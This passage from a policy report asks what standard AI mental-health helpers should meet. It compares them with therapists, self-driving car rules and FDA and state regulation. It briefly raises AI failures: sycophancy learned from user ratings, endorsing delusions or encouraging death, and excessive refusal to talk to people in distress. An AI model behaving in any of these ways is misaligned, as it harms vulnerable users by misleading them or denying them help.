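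Some of this conflict disappears if the standard depends on what help each person would otherwise get. An AI helper that replaces a therapist would have to match the therapist, while one for people who would otherwise have no help would only have to leave them better off. The advantage of this approach is that it judges the helper by what happens to the user.

The drawback of basing the standard on existing services is that a country with worse services would accept a worse AI helper. A health service that dismissed half its therapists would lower the standard for the software that replaced them. The FDA's advisers worried about a version of this problem, in which underserved groups get bots while everyone else gets people. Being better than no help may not be enough either, because an AI helper that does worse than a free online CBT course would be a poor choice even for someone who can't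 get a therapist.

A more radical view is that AI helpers are a different kind of service and shouldn't be compared with therapists at all. On this view, typing to a chatbot for five minutes before an exam should no more be judged as therapy than reading a self-help book. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, took this position at the FDA meeting, presenting Ash as a low-risk wellness product that existing guidance already covers. Diana Zuckerman, who heads the National Center for Health Research, argued at the same meeting that the distinction between wellness tools and mental health devices doesn't hold, because vulnerable users can go quickly from a mild problem to a crisis.

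Zuckerman's argument is stronger on safety, because users decide what they tell a chatbot, however it is labeled. Hull's is more persuasive on benefit, since a tool that helps people sleep before an exam may be worthwhile even if it never cures depression. But a company that advertises its product with results from depression trials can't reasonably object to having it compared with therapy.

### When an AI helper makes the total worse

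In a hypothetical group of 100 people with depression, 30 would have seen a therapist and 70 would have had nothing. If they respond at the rates from the therapy trials, 42% with therapy and 19% without, then without AI 12.6 of the 30 and 13.3 of the 70 respond, a total of 25.9.

We can add an AI helper with a response rate of 25%, which is about what an effect size of 0.21 would produce. That was the average effect size for generative chatbots in the November 2026 review. Purely for illustration, we also assume a response rate of 45% for people who use the helper alongside therapy.

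| Who uses the AI helper | Responders per 100 people |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 25.9 |
| The 70 without a therapist | 30.1 |
| The 70, and the other 30 alongside therapy | 31.0 |
| Everyone, and the 30 give up therapy | 25.0 |
| 28 of the 70, and 10 of the 30 who give up therapy | 25.9 |
| 28 of the 70, and all of the 30, who give up therapy | 22.5 |

Each untreated person who starts using the AI adds 0.06 responders on average (0.25 − 0.19), and each person who gives up therapy for it subtracts 0.17 (0.42 − 0.25). One person leaving therapy cancels the benefit to nearly three untreated people. If all 70 untreated people use the AI, the total falls below 25.9 only when about 25 of the 30 patients leave therapy. If only 28 of the 70 use it, the total falls below 25.9 when ten patients leave.

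A better AI helper changes the answer a great deal. At a response rate of 35%, 28 untreated users would add 4.5 responders, and even if all 30 patients gave up therapy, the loss would be only 2.1. If everyone used only the AI, the break-even response rate would be 25.9%, the average rate people would have achieved without it.

A rule that required the AI to match therapy's 42% response rate would block both versions. If no one would have given up therapy for the AI, blocking the weaker version would mean 4.2 fewer responders per 100 people, and blocking the better one would mean 11.2 fewer. Allowing the AI only for people without a therapist would be ideal on these numbers, but an app store can't check who has one.

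The calculation also assumes that nobody takes the place of a patient who leaves therapy. If one of the 70 does, that person's chance of responding rises from 25% to 42%, the departing patient's falls from 42% to 25%, and the total doesn't change. In a service with a long waiting list, patients who switch to AI therefore do little harm to the total, though they may be worse off themselves. Funders' decisions about therapy budgets may matter more than patients' choices, because the total falls if the service closes the places, for instance because an insurer decides that the app is enough.

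One reason to have a separate rule for safety is that response rates don't show whether an AI's maker did what it reasonably could to prevent harm. In a population of a million, if all 700,000 untreated people used the weaker AI, there would be 42,000 more responders. Suppose the AI also seriously harmed one user in 10,000, or 70 people. Many would accept that exchange for a medicine, but only if the maker had taken reasonable steps to prevent those 70 cases.

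### Common practice as a defence in court

Courts have long had to decide whether it is enough to do what everyone else does. In 1928, two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Radio forecasts would have warned the crews, but the tugs had no working receivers, and few tug owners supplied them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the American judge Learned Hand held that common practice was no defence. He reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device, so courts must have the final say on what care requires.

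Symptom questionnaires resemble those radios because they cost little, and patients deteriorate less often when the scores alert therapists to trouble. By Hand's reasoning, neither an AI developer nor a therapist could excuse leaving them out by pointing to therapists who don't use them.

English law has been more lenient toward doctors. John Bolam, a patient with depression, suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy in 1954. The hospital had given him no muscle relaxant and little physical restraint, and doctors disagreed about whether these precautions were wise. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the jury found for the hospital after the judge told them that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper, even if other doctors reject it.

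*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) limited this deference. A two-year-old boy had suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to attend him, and experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have put a tube in his airway. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that a judge may reject expert opinion that has no logical basis, though it expected this to be rare. It accepted the defence experts' reasoning in this case, and the family lost.

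English law requires doctors to be acceptably competent, so the corresponding baseline is the competent practitioner. An average standard would make about half of all doctors negligent, and neither English case sets one. *Bolam* also relies on a profession with its own training and ethics. AI developers have no comparable body of opinion, and if they formed one, it would consist of the companies whose products it was judging. Hand's approach suits AI developers better until independent experts agree on what good practice is.

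### Careful and competent drivers

Britain had to make a similar choice for self-driving cars. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the government to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes three standards that the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had considered earlier: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an at-fault accident, or safer than the average driver.

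Average human driving is a lower standard than it sounds, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A self-driving car that only matched it would be about as dangerous as a mix of good drivers and drunk ones. In research for the government, people accepted a "careful and competent" standard more readily once they understood that it was above average.

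Some respondents to the government wanted an even higher standard. The department rejected this in its June 2026 proposal because nobody had a measurable definition of one and it expected the extra requirements to delay the cars and their safety benefits. It also rejected numerical targets, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Britain has too few self-driving cars to show whether they meet such a target, and collision figures are available only after a car has been authorised.

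The government instead proposes to test behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to the weather. The Act's second aim is for road safety in Britain to be better with self-driving cars than it would have been without them. Under the draft principles, the cars should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users, so fewer deaths among drivers couldn't justify more among cyclists. British policy thus judges each car against a competent human driver, and road safety across the country against a version of the realistic alternative.

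A test of behaviour makes sense for AI helpers where the right behaviour is fairly clear. For example, a careful helper asks about suicide, doesn't endorse a delusion and knows when to involve someone else. Careful and competent treatment is harder to define. In the SUMMIT trial, providers who followed the treatment manual more closely did not get better results, so an AI could pass a detailed test of therapeutic skill without helping people more.

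*The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, is the best-known argument against waiting for very safe self-driving cars. They simulated American road deaths in 500 possible futures, comparing the release of cars 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Over the long run, early release saved more lives in every future, and in some it saved more than half a million. Small gains add up over many miles, and the cars improve faster once they are in use.

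Critics such as Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, object that a lower average death rate isn't enough. It can hide a shift of risk from reckless drivers to pedestrians, and it doesn't excuse a car that drives negligently. It is also hard to know that a car is 10% safer before releasing it. Kalra's own 2016 study with Susan Paddock showed that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show it was as safe as human drivers. That figure comes from applying the 3 / *n* rule from the previous section to the human rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A few early disasters might also turn the public against the technology and delay its benefits further.

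The argument for early release is stronger for AI helpers in that they often replace nothing, whereas a self-driving car usually replaces a human driver. But it is also weaker, because RAND's result depends on learning from use. Crashes are hard to miss, while a company that runs an AI helper seldom finds out which users recovered. If it learns from users' ratings instead, it may teach the AI to agree with them.

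### What regulators ask of AI helpers

By late September 2026, the FDA had authorised no generative AI device for a mental health condition, according to *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status page from the maker of a mental health app. The agency's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries at the time.

The FDA advisers who met in November 2025 wanted trials that excluded few patients and used stronger comparison groups than a waiting list. They also wanted developers to measure how well patients function and how often the AI misses a safety problem. They were more comfortable with AI treatment for mild depression than for moderate or severe depression, and thought trials might need to show that an AI working alone does as well as one with human involvement. They considered use by children much riskier. Their advice doesn't bind the FDA, and the meeting didn't cover general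 assistants such as ChatGPT.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices, which FDA (2026) announced as a first step towards a new approach. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) describes the main idea as evaluating AI somewhat as medicine evaluates clinicians. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, a device would first undergo standardised tests of safety, clinical skill and reliability. Its developer would then confirm its performance in more realistic settings, up to a full trial if the risks justified one. Both failing to escalate an emergency and sending everybody to hospital would count against a device.

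The FDA left the choice of human baseline open. DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes two possibilities: a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, and "a median clinician in practice". The difference can be large. If five clinicians are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. An AI that is right 85% of the time would do better than the median clinician but worse than the panel. For therapy, the panel would be most useful for questions with a fairly clear answer, such as whether a message signals danger.

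None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is for discussion only and is neither draft nor final guidance. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, clinicians and companies had sent in hundreds of comments by early November.

The FDA is letting some AI therapy reach patients through a pilot called TEMPO. According to MedTech Dive, companies in the pilot collect real-world data and don't need authorisation in advance. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* describes the service from Limbic, one of those companies, as 20-minute CBT sessions by phone with an AI voice. The sessions are for people with depression or anxiety who are on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people. A clinician remains responsible for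 each patient, gets safety alerts and can take over.

Medicare will reward providers in the scheme for patients' improvement. If it measures improvement only against each patient's own starting score, it will also pay for recoveries that would have happened anyway. A benchmark based on how much untreated patients improve would reduce that problem.

Several American states have done the opposite. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, which took effect in August 2025, aims to ensure that therapy comes from licensed or otherwise qualified professionals. National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025) reports that therapists may still use AI for administrative and supplementary work, and that the law is also meant to protect their jobs. The baseline here is a credential, so even the weakest licensed therapist could keep practicing, but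 an AI helper could not legally act as a therapist even if it got better results than any human therapist.

The blogger levon003 (2025) points out in *An Illinois AI therapy ban* that the law also exempts peer support and religious counselling. This looks like the double standard that defenders of typical practice complain about, because a volunteer with no proven skill may counsel a depressed person but a well-tested AI may not. Lawmakers could reply that a volunteer reaches few people and doesn't claim to provide therapy. That is a fair reason to regulate AI more strictly, but it does little to justify ignoring evidence about how well AI works.

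Five more states, including Colorado and Maine, restricted AI therapy chatbots in 2026, joining Illinois and Nevada (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026). Other states mainly regulate what a chatbot may claim. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that Tennessee and Idaho forbid chatbots to pose as qualified mental health professionals, while Utah allows chatbots that make the proper disclosures. The same product can therefore be legal in one state and criminal in another (Lopopolo, *U.S. states are all over the map*, 2026).

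Under February 2025 guidance from Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, whether a digital mental health product counts as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it for and what its software does. If it does count, the maker must show that it performs as claimed and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Limbic Access, a chatbot for referrals and assessments, was the first mental health AI certified as a Class IIa (moderate-risk) device. NICE, which writes England's treatment guidelines, compares new products with existing NHS care. In 2023 it allowed several older digital therapies into the NHS talking therapy service while researchers gathered more evidence.

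| Rule or proposal | What it asks for | Baseline it implies |
|---|---|---|
| FDA advisers, 2025 | Strong comparison groups; AI alone as good as AI with human involvement | Mostly human-supported care |
| FDA discussion paper, 2026 | Safety tests, then possibly a comparison with clinicians | Fixed standard, with expert consensus or typical practice |
| TEMPO pilot | A clinician in Limbic's service; data on outcomes | Patients' own improvement |
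| Illinois and similar state laws | A licensed professional | A credential, whatever the results |
| Tennessee, Idaho and Utah | Honest labelling | None; the AI is a separate kind of service |
| British device rules | Benefits that outweigh the risks | Fixed standard |
| NICE | Value compared with existing NHS care | Realistic alternative within the NHS |

Almost all the demanding rules apply to products that claim to treat people, but most people probably use general assistants. Strict rules for therapy products may therefore push people towards products that nobody has tested as treatment. For many potential users of Therabot, which has been tested, the realistic alternative is an untested AI helper. In August 2026, Therabot was still unavailable to the public, while anyone could open ChatGPT.

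### A floor for safety and a comparison for benefit

A mixed rule could avoid the worst results of each standard. It would set a fixed minimum for safety and judge benefit against what people would otherwise get. The British approach to cars is roughly like this, and the FDA's discussion paper could lead to something similar.

The minimum could include requirements that are cheap and easy to check. For example, an AI helper would have to ask about suicide when there are warning signs, track symptoms every week, and have a named company that is liable for harm. It would also have to respond appropriately to a large set of test messages. The therapists in Moore and colleagues' study responded appropriately to 93% of such messages, which might be a starting point for the pass mark. For the most dangerous failures, such as encouraging someone to die, the limit should be far stricter than any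 human average. The minimum must also penalise excessive caution, or developers will meet it by building helpers that refuse to talk to anyone in distress.

What the AI's benefit is compared with would depend on how it is used. If a health service offers the AI to people on a waiting list, it should help them more than waiting does, and preferably more than a free self-help course. If an insurer wants to replace therapists with the AI, it should match therapists' typical results for the same kind of patient. The AI with a 25% response rate in the example above would pass the first test but fail the second. The stricter test would therefore apply to those who can cut therapy places, and most of the danger of displacement comes from them.

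The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, whose clients would save money, strongly favours this. Abrams told the FDA's advisers that the agency too often approves products first and looks for problems later. The exchange is easier to defend when the uncertainty is about whether a product helps than when it is about whether it is safe. If an AI helper proves useless, its users lose time and may put off better help. Monitoring can stop this from continuing, but it can't undo a death caused by an unsafe product.

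Somebody has to choose the number for a fixed minimum, and one that is too strict would again cause harmful delay. Checking a strict limit on rare failures also takes tens of thousands of conversations. A large company can run that many with simulated users, but simulated users may not write as real ones do. Regulators could let a product start with a small number of closely supervised patients and expand as evidence accumulates.

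The standard should also rise as practice improves. If a new method halves missed emergencies at little cost, the old failure rate is no longer acceptable for AI or people, just as working radios raised the standard of care for tug owners. A regulator could review the minimum every year or two and announce increases in advance to give developers time to adapt.

A standard for benefit that is tied to human results could fall even if no therapist got worse. Suppose half of therapists' patients have mild depression and a response rate of 50%, and the other half have severe depression and a response rate of 34%, for an average of 42%. If all the patients with mild depression move to AI helpers, the therapists' average drops to 34%, and so does the standard for the next AI. Regulators would need to compare patients of similar severity and keep the old benchmark as a lower limit. They would also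 need results from some therapists who work without AI, because results from therapists who rely on it would not measure what people can do by themselves.
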